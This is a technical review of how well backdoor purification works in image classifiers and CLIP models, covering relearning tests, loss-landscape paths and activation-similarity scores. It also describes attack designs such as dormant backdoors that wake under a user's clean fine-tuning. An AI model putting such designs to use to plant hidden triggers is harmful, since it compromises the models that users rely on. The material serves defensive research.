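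A network that has learned a backdoor does not always relearn it quickly after purification. The exactly purified models started as the same backdoored networks as the other purified models, but their ASR after relearning was at most 3.25 percentage points above the clean control's across all the networks, datasets and poisoning rates that Min and colleagues report. Min and colleagues attribute the other models' faster relearning to their weights staying too close to those of the backdoored model.

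This does not prove that exact purification erases everything, because the method trains the model to give the correct label when the trigger is present. The model may therefore have learned to ignore the trigger, and the few poisoned images in the relearning test would have to overcome that training. In three of the four combinations of network and poisoning rate tested with the label-consistent attack, the exactly purified model learned the backdoor more slowly than the clean control or at about the same speed.

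Neither control can distinguish a surviving link to the target label from surviving neurons that detect the trigger, but changing the target label in the relearning test could. For example, the original target might be "aeroplane". If the purified model learned to classify images with the old trigger as "ship" as quickly as it relearned "aeroplane", only the ability to detect the trigger would have survived. If it relearned "aeroplane" much faster, some of the link probably survived too.

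The test also requires both the model's weights and the trigger, so a defender normally cannot run it on a suspect model. An attacker who can fine-tune the purified model gains only a little from fast relearning, since they could plant a new backdoor with more poisoned images. The practical risk is greater when the owner fine-tunes a purified model on data from an unreliable source, because a few poisoned images among a thousand could be enough to restore the backdoor.

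### Clean fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back

Restoring a backdoor may not require any poisoned images. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, observed that when they planted a backdoor, unlearned it and then fine-tuned the model again, the backdoor often partly returned. They cite this as the inspiration for their attack but give no figures. Li, Zhai and colleagues had left out the final fine-tuning step of Fine-Pruning for a similar reason.

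This complicates the relearning results, because at least 990 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each relearning set were clean, and some of the increase in ASR may come from them and not from the poisoned images. The clean control cannot measure this effect, since it has no backdoor to restore. Repeating the test with no poisoned images would check for it, and would also give the first point on the curve described above. If the ASR still rose, that would be even stronger evidence of a leftover backdoor, but it would be wrong to say that the model had relearned the backdoor from five examples.

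Clean fine-tuning is a common way to remove a backdoor, but it can also restore one. Weight changes that improve performance on ordinary pictures can either weaken an active backdoor or undo the changes that suppressed one.

### Backdoors designed to wake under fine-tuning

Some attackers rely on this effect, releasing a model that ignores the trigger and expecting the user's fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. The initial ASR is low because the attacker designed it that way, not because a defender only partly repaired the model.

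Shin and Park planted an ordinary backdoor, then trained the model on triggered images with correct labels, as in exact purification, but updated only some of its layers. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger, the ASR fell from 97.09% to 0.07%, then rose to 94.07% after fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images. For SSBA on a VGG-16, it fell from 99.69% to 0.60%, then rose to only 48.54%. Fine-tuning on clean images with light JPEG compression instead raised it to 97.98%.

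Exact purification had different results in two studies that both used the real trigger with correct labels. The backdoor in Shin and Park's models came back without any poisoned images, while the models that Min and colleagues repaired hardly responded to the trigger even after training on poisoned images. The right training data is apparently not enough, and the repair also has to change the right weights.

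In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for CLIP models. They simulated a user's fine-tuning on ImageNet and adjusted the weights and the trigger together, so that the trigger would work after fine-tuning while the released model behaved like the original. They then fine-tuned this model, and models with ordinary backdoors, on five other datasets. The table gives the ASR (%) before and after clean fine-tuning.

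| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | Dormant Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.16 → 4.49 | 99.96 → 28.72 | 0.13 → 99.16 |
| Flowers102 | 99.51 → 20.58 | 99.89 → 32.89 | 0.11 → 99.19 |
| Food101 | 99.83 → 40.15 | 98.75 → 44.80 | 0.61 → 99.63 |
| OxfordPets | 99.40 → 56.98 | 99.02 → 86.15 | 0.12 → 99.58 |
| SUN397 | 97.92 → 63.58 | 99.18 → 64.57 | 0.24 → 99.67 |

The same fine-tuning weakened every ordinary backdoor and activated every dormant one. The return of a dormant backdoor is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary backdoors survive purification. It does show that a model with an ASR near zero can still contain a backdoor that becomes effective after a few epochs of clean training.

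The standard set-up trained only a small number of added weights, but the dormant backdoor also worked with other kinds of fine-tuning. In tests on Caltech101, the ASR was 96.50% when the user fine-tuned the whole model and at least 94% with every method tested. Li, Wang and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task, but they used the first class of each dataset as the target, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They also don't report the ASR of a clean model after the same fine-tuning. Their trigger is an optimised pattern that can change each pixel by up to 10 brightness levels. Such patterns can fool clean models, so some of the trigger's success may not depend on the backdoor.

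*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier designs often failed when the user fine-tuned every layer for a rather different task, with the ASR falling to between 1% and 3%. Jin and colleagues trained the backdoor together with the user's expected task before suppressing the backdoor. In a test of a ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial photographs with 45 classes, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 87.05%. The ASR before fine-tuning was 0.01%, but this is not very informative because the released model could not yet do the task and labelled only 2.09% of these photographs correctly.

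The experiment is more relevant to purification when the model is repaired after the user's fine-tuning. In that order, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR from 87.05% to 20.13%, but clean accuracy fell to 61.69%. Further fine-tuning on clean images restored accuracy to 92.38% but also raised the ASR to 47.63%. Jin and colleagues also tried MIMIC, which trains the model to imitate a reference model. With a pruned copy as the reference, the ASR fell to 2.89% and rose to 25.06% after clean fine-tuning, with large differences between runs. With a truly clean reference, it fell to 0.33% and rose to only 6.70%. About 2.2% of the test photographs belong to the target class and count towards these rates, so 6.70% is at most a weak return of the backdoor.

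The attacker built the backdoor in these repaired models to survive fine-tuning, so an ordinary backdoor might return less often. The trigger itself may also cause part of the response. Jin and colleagues optimised it on fine-tuned copies of the original encoder before they planted the backdoor, so it could work to some extent on a clean model too. The main results do not include a clean model as a control.

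The attack also has limits. It depends on the attacker guessing the user's task. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers almost never worked after the user fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, even though the ten labels were the same. CLIP-Inspector, a defence that works only on CLIP models, detected the backdoor in all five models tested. It reconstructed the trigger and used it to reduce the ASR to 2.15%, which is about the share of photographs that belong to the target class anyway.

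## Loss-landscape explanations for shallow purification

Min and colleagues attribute fast relearning to where purification leaves a model's weights. They argue that ordinary methods end soon after the trigger stops working, so a little training can bring the backdoor back, whereas exact purification moves the weights much further from those of the backdoored model. They support this by mixing the weights of backdoored and purified models and testing the resulting models.

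### Basins, barriers and straight paths

A network's loss measures its error on a given set of images and labels, and it changes with the network's weights. The loss landscape is a map in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height at that point is the loss. The map would have two dimensions for a network with two weights, but a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its map has about 11 million dimensions.

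Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and a barrier is a stretch of higher loss on a path between two low-loss points. The loss depends on which images and labels are used to compute it, so a model can be in a basin for clean images and still have high loss on triggered images with the target label.

The simplest path between two models mixes their weights in every proportion:

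W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

Here W₀ stands for the weights of the backdoored model and W₁ for those of the purified one. At t = 0.3, each weight is 70% of the backdoored model's value plus 30% of the purified model's. The two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss L along this path never rises above the same mixture of the losses at its ends:

L(W(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(W₀) + t·L(W₁)

Min and colleagues tracked the backdoor along the path by replacing the loss with the backdoor error, 1 − ASR. This error is 0 when the trigger always works and 1 when it never does.

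A hypothetical classifier with two weights, u and v, shows what such a path can reveal. The score for an image's true label is u × c, where c measures how clearly the image shows its object and is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the test images. The score for the target label is v if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs the label with the higher score, so if u is 1, the ASR is the share of test images for which c is below v.

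The backdoored model has u = 1 and v = 2, so its ASR is 100%. A shallow repair lowers v to 0.4, and a deep one lowers it to −4. Both repairs reduce the ASR to 0% without changing any answer on clean images. The table shows the path from each repaired model back to the backdoored model.

| t | v, shallow repair | ASR (%) | v, deep repair | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (repaired) | 0.4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
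| 0.75 | 0.8 | 30 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 70 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 100 | 1.4 | 90 |
| 0 (backdoored) | 2 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

Suppose brief training on poisoned images raises v by 0.8. The shallow repair then has v = 1.2 and an ASR of 70%, while the deep repair has v = −3.2 and still does not respond to the trigger. This difference was visible in the paths but not in the ASR of the repaired models.

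### What the path measurements found

Real models behaved much like the two repairs in the example. The ordinary purified models of Min and colleagues had regained an ASR of more than 20%, averaged over the attacks, once more than half of the weight came from the backdoored model. The exactly purified model's ASR was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share of the weight passed 80%.

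Min and colleagues also interpolated between ordinary purified models and the exactly purified one, using a ResNet-18 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The ASR stayed low along the whole path. They conclude from these two results that the purified models share one basin and that a barrier separates it from the backdoored model's basin.

The word "basin" is a little misleading here. For backdoor error, the backdoored model is in a valley and the purified models are on a high plateau, where the error is close to 1. Along the path from the backdoored model to a purified one, the error rises and does not fall again. The path meets the formal definition of a barrier because the error rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends. For exact purification at t = 0.2, for instance, that average is about 0.2, while the measured error is near 1. But the path does not cross a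 hill between two valleys, and the difference between the ends only means that one model responds to the trigger and the other does not.

On clean images there was almost no barrier between the backdoored and purified models, so they are in the same basin for the ordinary task. Because the mixtures still classified clean images well, their low ASR did not come from damage to the network.

All the purified models are on the plateau, yet most relearned the backdoor within five epochs, while the exactly purified ones hardly relearned it. Min and colleagues attribute this difference to how far the models are from the plateau's edge. Ordinary methods leave a model near the edge, where the ASR rises again after a fairly short move towards the backdoored weights, and exact purification leaves it well inside.

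### A fraction of a path is not a distance

In the two-weight example, the trigger stops working altogether when v falls to 0.5, from 2 in the backdoored model. v reaches 0.5 at 94% of the way to the shallow repair (t = 0.94) and 25% of the way to the deep one (t = 0.25). t differs only because the path to the deep repair is longer.

Exact purification could therefore keep a low ASR down to t = 0.2 either because it moved the weights further than other methods in a similar direction or because it moved them in a direction in which the backdoor fails sooner. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the length of each path as well as its shape.

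Path length alone would not be enough either. If we add a third weight that affects no output, and the shallow repair changes it by 10, the repaired model is about 10.1 units from the backdoored one, further than the deep repair at 6. Its ASR along the path and its response to relearning do not change.

Experiments also suggest that the direction in which the weights move matters. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, added random noise to the weights of a backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Its clean accuracy fell to 21%, but the trigger still produced the target label 97% of the time. A badly damaged model may give that label for many pictures with or without a trigger, so 97% could overstate how well the backdoor survived. Even so, moving the weights randomly ruined ordinary classification without stopping the attack. FST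 forces the final layer away from its old weights, but its models still relearned the backdoor easily.

### The order of the neurons

Straight paths have a further weakness, which a different network with two weights can illustrate. It takes a number x and calculates

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network outputs the absolute value of x. Swapping the weights gives the same outputs. But halfway along the straight line between these two settings, both weights are 0, and the network outputs 0 for every x.

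Larger networks have the same property, called permutation invariance. The neurons in a hidden layer can be in any order, as long as the next layer's weights are in the matching order. If W_l is the table of weights in layer l and P_l is a matrix that reorders that layer's neurons, the reordered network has the weights

P_l · W_l · P_{l−1}ᵀ

where the last factor undoes the reordering of the layer before.

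Reordering the neurons of a shallowly purified model would not change its outputs. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned images would also restore the backdoor just as fast, because gradient descent works the same way whatever the order of the neurons. But the straight path from the reordered model to the backdoored one would run through very different weights, and the ASR would probably stay low along much of it. The model would look deeply purified without being any harder to retune, so a long stretch of low ASR cannot itself be what protects a model.

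This does not undermine Min and colleagues' comparison, because all their purified models started from the same backdoored network, and fine-tuning or pruning is unlikely to rearrange its neurons. But the test is unsuitable for a clean control model from a separate training run, whose neurons are in a different order. A tester would first have to align the two networks, for example by pairing neurons that respond similarly to the same images.

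### Curved paths as a repair

Researchers had already used paths between models to remove backdoors. Zhao and colleagues trained two backdoored VGG networks on the same CIFAR-10 data, with a trigger in the bottom right corner of 10% of the images. They then joined the two models with a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂

The two backdoored models, w₁ and w₂, stay fixed, and a third set of weights, θ, determines the shape of the curve. Training picks random values of t and adjusts θ until the models on the curve classify a small set of clean images well.

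The models at both ends of the curve had an ASR close to 100%, but most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 barely responded to the trigger. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 had an ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%. Fine-tuning on the same images gave an ASR of 1.5% and a clean accuracy of 84%. The advantage over fine-tuning was larger for a ResNet trained on photographs of house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods reached a clean accuracy of 89%, but the ASR was 4.3% at t = 0.2 and 63% after fine-tuning.

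At t = 0.1, the formula takes 81% of each weight from the first backdoored model, 18% from θ and 1% from the second. On the straight paths of Min and colleagues, only the exactly purified model kept a low ASR when that much of each weight came from a backdoored model. The networks and attacks differ, and θ may be far from the first model, so taking 18% from it could change the weights a lot. The comparison still shows that the share taken from backdoored models is a poor measure of how much of the backdoor is left. Zhao and colleagues judged their repair by its ASR, so it is unclear whether their models would resist relearning the backdoor.

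Most defenders have only one suspect model. For them, Zhao and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a copy on clean images and using it as the other end of the curve. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can fail, using an SSBA backdoor in a ResNet-18. The slightly fine-tuned copy was still in the same basin as the original model for triggered images, as was every model on the curve between them.

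Peng and colleagues solved this with permutation invariance. They reorder the neurons in a copy of the model so that each layer's activations differ as much as possible from the original's. The copy has the same backdoor, but its weights are in a different basin. They then train a curve between the two models on clean images and take a model from the middle. This training keeps the loss on clean images low all along the curve, but it doesn't constrain the loss for giving triggered images the target label, which rises steeply. A second curve, towards the original model with its neurons realigned, recovers clean accuracy lost on the first.

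The method needs no class labels beyond those used in the original training, so it also works for image encoders such as CLIP's. In ordinary classification, Peng and colleagues report results comparable to those of leading defences. These results support the idea that a repair should move the weights out of the region around the backdoored ones. But the two ends of their first curve are equally backdoored, so a barrier between two models cannot show that either has lost its backdoor.

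### Do connected models use the same cues?

A model can label a cow correctly from its shape or from the grass behind it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether low-loss paths can join models that rely on different cues. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a new background, leave the performance of both intact.

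For their main test, they added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 pictures, with its position indicating the class. The box looks like a BadNets patch, but it appeared in every class and its position always matched the correct label. They trained models on this data, fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes, and examined the straight path between the weights before and after fine-tuning.

The effect of fine-tuning depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After fine-tuning at a small or medium rate, the models usually still had a barrier-free path to their originals and still relied on the box. A large rate produced a barrier, and the models stopped relying on the box. The exception was models trained on data in which the box always identified the class. They had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to change them whatever the learning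 rate.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of ResNet-18 models trained first on a set of pictures in which 60% contained the box, and then on 2,500 pictures without it. The second method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the training loss. One creates a barrier on the straight path to the original model, and the other makes the features of each class the same with and without the box.

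| Test pictures | Medium-rate fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Correct box, unrelated picture | 83.4 | 8.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left a model that mostly followed the box cue, even when the picture showed something else. The other method nearly removed this dependence, and it needed both of its extra terms to do so. The barrier makes the new model differ from the old one, and the second term determines how it differs. The method also needs pictures that contain the cue, so it is close to exact purification, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot use it.

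Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models rely on different cues if the straight path between their weights crosses a loss barrier, even after their neurons are aligned. They prove this for a simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones. Models that rely on different cues can still sometimes be joined by a straight path without a barrier, especially if the cues are about equally complex.

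These findings help explain why plain fine-tuning on clean images often leaves a backdoor fully working. They are less informative about purified models with a low ASR, whose response to the trigger has already changed. A loss barrier for triggered images would only confirm that change, and the absence of a barrier for clean images does not prove that the old mechanism remains.

### Does the position cause the relearning?

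The path measurements and the relearning tests agree, but they compare only one deep repair, exact purification, with five shallow ones. Exact purification also uses different training data from the others, which could slow relearning regardless of where the weights end up in the loss landscape.

The training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the backdoor came back in Shin and Park's models even with the same kind of data. Changing a model's position directly is a better test, and Min and colleagues came close to this with Path-Aware Minimization, a repair that pushes a model away from the backdoored one along the path. When they increased the strength of the push from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR of a Blended backdoor after relearning fell from 33.29% to 0.30%. The stronger push also lowered the ASR before relearning from 6.33% to 1.00% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage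 points, so the model's position was not the only thing that changed.

Later results weaken the case. In their 2026 paper on forgetting, Zhu and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models using the real triggers, much as in exact purification, and then ran the relearning test for ten attacks. The ASR was 2.60% or less for eight attacks, but it reached 26.10% for SSBA and 70.80% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. The results table has no clean control, so we can't tell whether a clean model might learn the Refool trigger just as quickly. If a clean model would learn it more slowly, then a repair with the real trigger can be shallow too.

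Two experiments that need fairly little compute would separate the effect of position from that of training data. The first would use mixtures on the path between the backdoored and the exactly purified model. At t = 0.3, the ASR is still low, but the mixture is near the edge of the plateau. If position matters, this mixture should relearn the backdoor much faster than the exactly purified model. The second would continue the path beyond an ordinary purified model, for example to t = 1.5. If clean accuracy stays high, relearning should become slower.

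Tracking the weights during relearning would also help test the explanation, which assumes that a few poisoned images move the model back towards its old weights. They might instead move it to new weights where the trigger works, and the distance to the old weights would then be largely irrelevant.

### Purification as incomplete forgetting

Zhu and colleagues start from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Training such a model on a new task often destroys what it learned from an earlier one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This is normally a problem, but a defender wants the model to forget the backdoor. The researchers treat purification as a third task, learned after the ordinary task and the backdoor, and ask what that task must be like to make the model forget the backdoor but not the ordinary task.

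The argument uses a linear approximation. When the weights change by Δ, the output for a picture x changes by g(x)·Δ, where g(x) describes how sensitive the output is to each weight and stays fixed during training. Let b be the change in weights from learning the backdoor and u the change from unlearning it. The purified model gives the same outputs as a clean one if

g(x)·(b + u) = 0

for both clean and triggered pictures. If the backdoor does not affect clean pictures, g(x)·b is 0 for them, so g(x)·u must be 0 as well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that unlearning should run directly against the backdoor's change and at right angles to the changes that matter for the ordinary task. The ideal is u = −b.

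That choice is one of many that satisfy the equation, because a network has far more weights than the equation has conditions. The sum b + u can therefore be nonzero while every tested output is still correct.

In the first two-weight example, a clean model would have v = 0, so the backdoor changed v by +2 and complete unlearning would change it by −2. The shallow repair changed v by −1.6, leaving a fifth of the backdoor in place. The deep repair changed it by −6, three times the change needed. Min and colleagues recommend moving further from the backdoored model, while Zhu and colleagues recommend returning to where a clean model would be. Some exactly purified models learned the backdoor more slowly than the clean control, which suggests that exact purification can overshoot, a result that a defender may welcome but that is not the same as forgetting the backdoor.

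The newer account has the advantage of explaining why some attacks are harder to repair than others. If the backdoor and the ordinary task depend on the same weights, no change can remove the backdoor without disturbing the task. Zhu and colleagues say this overlap occurs in three attacks: Refool, SIG, and Narcissus, which adds an optimised pattern to correctly labelled pictures. After Path-Aware Minimization, relearning restored these backdoors to between 69.62% and 82.50%, compared with 1.90% to 58.10% for five other standard attacks. Repairs with the real trigger fit this account less well, because Refool returned but SIG and Narcissus barely did.

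The evidence for treating the backdoor as a separate task is also thin. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger on both tasks together, on the backdoor first, and on the ordinary task first. All three models ended with similar accuracy and ASR. But when the backdoor came first, they kept 1% of the poisoned images, about 50, in the data for the remaining 80 epochs. Five such images can restore a BadNets backdoor in five epochs, so these 50 may have preserved the backdoor. They did not repeat the check for attacks in which the two tasks overlap, and they acknowledge that BI-BAU, the repair they derive from this theory, may fail when the overlap is very strong.

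Under the linear approximation, g(x) is fixed, so each training step changes the outputs by an amount that depends only on g and the current outputs. Two models with the same g and the same outputs would therefore relearn at the same speed, even if their weights differed. A purified model could relearn faster than a clean one only if its outputs already differed, for instance because the target label was a close second on triggered pictures, a difference the ASR does not measure.

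Comparing the target label's score in purified and clean models before relearning would test the prediction. If the purified models give it a higher score, much of the remaining backdoor is visible in the outputs, and a defender who knows the trigger could measure it without retraining. If the scores match and the purified models still relearn faster, the linear theory leaves out something important, probably in the features the network computes before choosing a label.

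## Measuring what remains in the activations

Researchers can look for leftover features directly by comparing a purified model's activations with those of the backdoored model it came from. Zhu and colleagues did this in their 2024 paper before searching for altered triggers. Their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient, is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. It does not depend on the output label, so it can detect a response to the trigger even when the attack success rate (ASR) is zero.

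### How the score works

The calculation starts by finding the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger. In an image network, these are channels, the grids of numbers that filters produce. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined a channel's trigger-activated change as

TAC = (1/n) · Σ ‖F(x) − F(x')‖

Here F(x) is the channel's output for a clean image, F(x') is its output for the same image with the trigger, and n is the number of images. The bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the trigger changes a channel's output from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 3, 5), the difference is (0, 0, 3, 4) and its length is 5. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that a few channels in some layers had far higher values than the rest.

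The next step compares the chosen channels in two models, using triggered images. The two sets of activations may differ in scale or in the order of the neurons, so Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. It measures whether pairs of images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. The simplest version is

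CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with a row for each image and a column for each number in the chosen channels. Each column is centred by subtracting its average from every entry. CKA is 1 if the two sets match after rotation and rescaling, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Finally, the score rescales the similarity in each layer and averages the results over all layers:

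score = average of (S_PB − S_CB) / (S_BB − S_CB)

S_PB is the similarity between the purified and backdoored models, and S_CB is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. S_BB compares the backdoored model with itself, so it is always 1. As a hypothetical example, if S_PB is 0.85 and S_CB is 0.40 at one layer, that layer's score is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. If S_PB were 0.30 instead, the score would be negative (−0.17), because the purified model would resemble the backdoored model less than the clean model does.

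### What purified models scored

Purified models kept substantial scores even when their ASR was close to zero. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU scored relatively low, while FST scored high. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the low scores come from training that resembles adversarial training, whereas FST mainly disrupts activations by giving a layer new random weights. They also visualized the activations in the last four convolutional layers. The neurons that reacted most to the trigger in the backdoored model still stood out in the purified one.

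For each attack, the team then correlated the purified models' scores with the success of white-box re-activation, and found a strong correlation in most cases. They conclude that the more of a backdoor remains, the easier it is to re-activate, and that the score can indicate how secure a model is.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since each rests on at most six purification methods. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For four of the seven attacks, Neural Cleanse left the model unchanged, so the model's score must be 1, and re-activation succeeded at least 99% of the time. If the correlations include these models, a single unchanged one could account for much of the correlation for its attack. For BadNets, the six success rates were all between 93.10% and 97.93%, which leaves little variation to explain.

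White-box success is also a poor measure of a leftover backdoor, because the search succeeds on most images even with clean CIFAR-10 models, which score 0 by definition.

### The FST exception

FST fits the pattern less well when the tester can only query the model. Despite its high score, its average ASR in that setting was 55.27%, compared with 75.10% for the lower-scoring FT-SAM. Zhu and colleagues think this may be because FST reinitialises the final layer, which cuts the connection between the backdoor's activations and the output.

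For example, suppose one feature has the value 3 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the backdoored model, the final layer multiplies it by 2 and adds the result, 6, to the target label's score. If a repair changes that weight to −0.5, the trigger lowers the target label's score by 1.5 instead. The feature still responds to the trigger as before, so comparing the two models' features would show no change.

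This would be an odd outcome for FST, whose purpose is to change the features. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), FST's penalty for returning to the old final layer is

α · ⟨w, w₀⟩

Here w₀ and w are the old and new weights of the final layer, the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The defender cannot observe the backdoor's features without the trigger, so the method changes the final layer and relies on the features to change in response. A high score suggests that the features changed little.

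The exception is less clear than it looks from the averages. SAU and NAD had lower query-only averages than FST, and FST's average depends heavily on the LF attack. The search reached only 1.16% on LF, below the unaltered trigger's 5.43%, so it probably got stuck. Without LF, FST's average rises to 64.29%, higher than those of NAD, I-BAU and SAU on the same six attacks.

A direct test would be to put the backdoored model's final layer back on the FST model. If the original trigger worked again, the features would have survived and FST would have cut only their link to the output. This is a form of model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured by stitching, and notes that CKA values have no intuitive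 meaning.

If Zhu and colleagues are right about FST, it removes the backdoor from the model's behaviour but leaves features that detect the trigger. Such a feature is not a backdoor if it has no effect on the label, since the model no longer follows the attacker's rule. Further training could still rebuild a backdoor from it, which would fit the ease with which FST models relearned theirs. But the low-scoring I-BAU models relearned theirs at least as easily, so a surviving detector cannot be the only reason for fast relearning.

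### What the comparison can miss

Centring creates a problem because the comparison uses only triggered images. Suppose a neuron's activations on three clean pictures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the trigger adds 3 to each in the backdoored model. A perfect repair returns them to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After centring, both models' activations are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so CKA is 1 and the backdoor appears fully intact. Including the same three pictures without the trigger would lower CKA to about 0.03. Real triggers do not affect every picture equally, but in some neurons a fixed patch may add nearly the same amount to each activation.

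CKA also ignores overall scale. If purification reduced all the chosen activations to a tenth of their size, the similarity would still be 1, even though the trigger might no longer have enough influence to change the label.

The score also depends on the choice of clean model. A purified model starts as a copy of the backdoored one and may keep most of its ordinary features, while the clean model is trained separately. The calculation picks neurons by their position in the backdoored model, and the neurons in the same positions in the clean model may do something unrelated. A purified model could therefore score well above 0 with no backdoor left. Scoring an exactly purified model, or repeating the calculation with neurons that do not react to the trigger, would help show how large this effect is.

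The score is also much noisier in some layers than in others. If S_CB is 0.95, a fall in S_PB from 0.97 to 0.96 halves the layer's score from 0.4 to 0.2. Such high similarities can arise for purely statistical reasons. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for random data when there are far more features than images. Even ten channels of 32 × 32 numbers give 10,240 features per image.

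### Do low scores predict slow relearning?

Researchers still usually judge repairs by output measures. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* lists clean accuracy and ASR among the standard measures. But a different team, Zhu and colleagues, used the backdoor existence coefficient in their 2026 paper on forgetting to check whether repairs were complete.

They found that the score can fall below 0, so they converted it to a scale from 0 to 1:

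new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 · (score − 0.5)))

On this scale, a clean model scores 0.12 and a backdoored one 0.88. The measurement uses only the last 10 of the 20 convolutional layers, because early layers detect more general features and are more sensitive to noise.

The same paper includes relearning tests but does not compare their results with the converted scores. The table shows the converted score and the ASR (%) after relearning for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A dash means the original trigger still worked more than 10% of the time before relearning.

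| Attack | BTI-DBF, score | BTI-DBF, relearned | ANP, score | ANP, relearned | SAU, score | SAU, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.16 | 88.60 | 0.62 | 3.60 | 0.17 | 96.90 |
| Blended | – | – | 0.59 | 27.50 | 0.12 | 45.20 |
| WaNet | 0.22 | 97.70 | 0.58 | 6.90 | 0.18 | 96.10 |
| Refool | – | – | 0.32 | 75.00 | 0.10 | 88.50 |
| Input-Aware | 0.08 | 29.10 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 0.11 | 68.50 |
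| SSBA | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 44.90 | 0.04 | 73.50 |
| Narcissus | 0.16 | 95.42 | – | – | – | – |

Across these 17 cases, higher scores tended to go with lower relearning rates (the correlation is about −0.5), the opposite of what we would expect if the score measured how much of a backdoor is left to relearn. Models purified with SAU scored close to a clean model or lower, yet most of them relearned the backdoor readily. The BadNets model purified with ANP had one of the highest scores, 0.62, but hardly relearned the backdoor. Its score was also slightly higher than that of an I-BAU model in which the Narcissus trigger still worked 99.68% of the time.

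On WaNet, BI-BAU, the paper's own repair, scored almost the same as SAU (0.1764 and 0.1765), but the ASR after relearning was 12.80% for BI-BAU and 96.10% for SAU. The team treats BI-BAU's low scores as evidence that it removes the backdoor's features rather than suppressing the behaviour. SAU's scores are equally low, so this is hard to accept without the relearning results.

The scores and relearning rates may come from different training runs, which would weaken the comparison. For example, the paper reports an ASR for Blended after BTI-DBF of 5.60% in one set of results and 82.60% in another. The score may still be useful for comparing attacks under a single method. With BTI-DBF, the models that scored lowest relearned least, but this comparison covers only five models.

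### Adding the effect on the output

A neuron's reaction to the trigger matters only if it influences the label. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) criticises trigger-activated change because a channel can respond strongly to the trigger but have little effect on later layers. The paper's alternative measure combines the response with an estimate of the channel's influence on the output. It also compares the response with that of a clean model, since a large change to the picture will affect activations in any network. The paper presents the measure as a way to find a few influential channels that react to the trigger, not as a complete test for backdoors in the weights.

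*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies trigger-activated change to language models but defines it differently. It averages the change vectors instead of their lengths, then compares the resulting directions across triggers. Each average gives a direction much like the backdoor direction in image models, and it keeps the constant shift that centring removes.

### Looking for backdoor neurons without the trigger

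All these measurements require the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues proposed a substitute that requires only the weights. For each channel, they calculated an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in the picture. In their BadNets model, channels with a high limit tended to have a high trigger-activated change. Pruning such channels is fast. However, in the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, it reduced the average ASR over eight attacks only from 99.64% to 55.13%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 89.91% to 70.35%.

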